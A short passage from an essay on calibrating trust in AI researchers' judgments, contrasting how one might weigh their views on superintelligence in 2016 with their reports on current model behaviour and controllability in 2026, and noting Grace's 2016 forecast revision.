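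People can pass this test and still give researchers more weight now than in 2016. Someone might think AI researchers are reliable about current systems but not about the distant future. In 2016, that person would have given little weight to researchers' views on superintelligence, which most researchers thought was decades away. In 2026, the same person would give more weight to researchers' descriptions of what their own models do in tests, and just as much to reports that the models were easy to control. Grace also passed the test in 2016, when she moved her guess about general AI later because machine-learning researchers disagreed with her.
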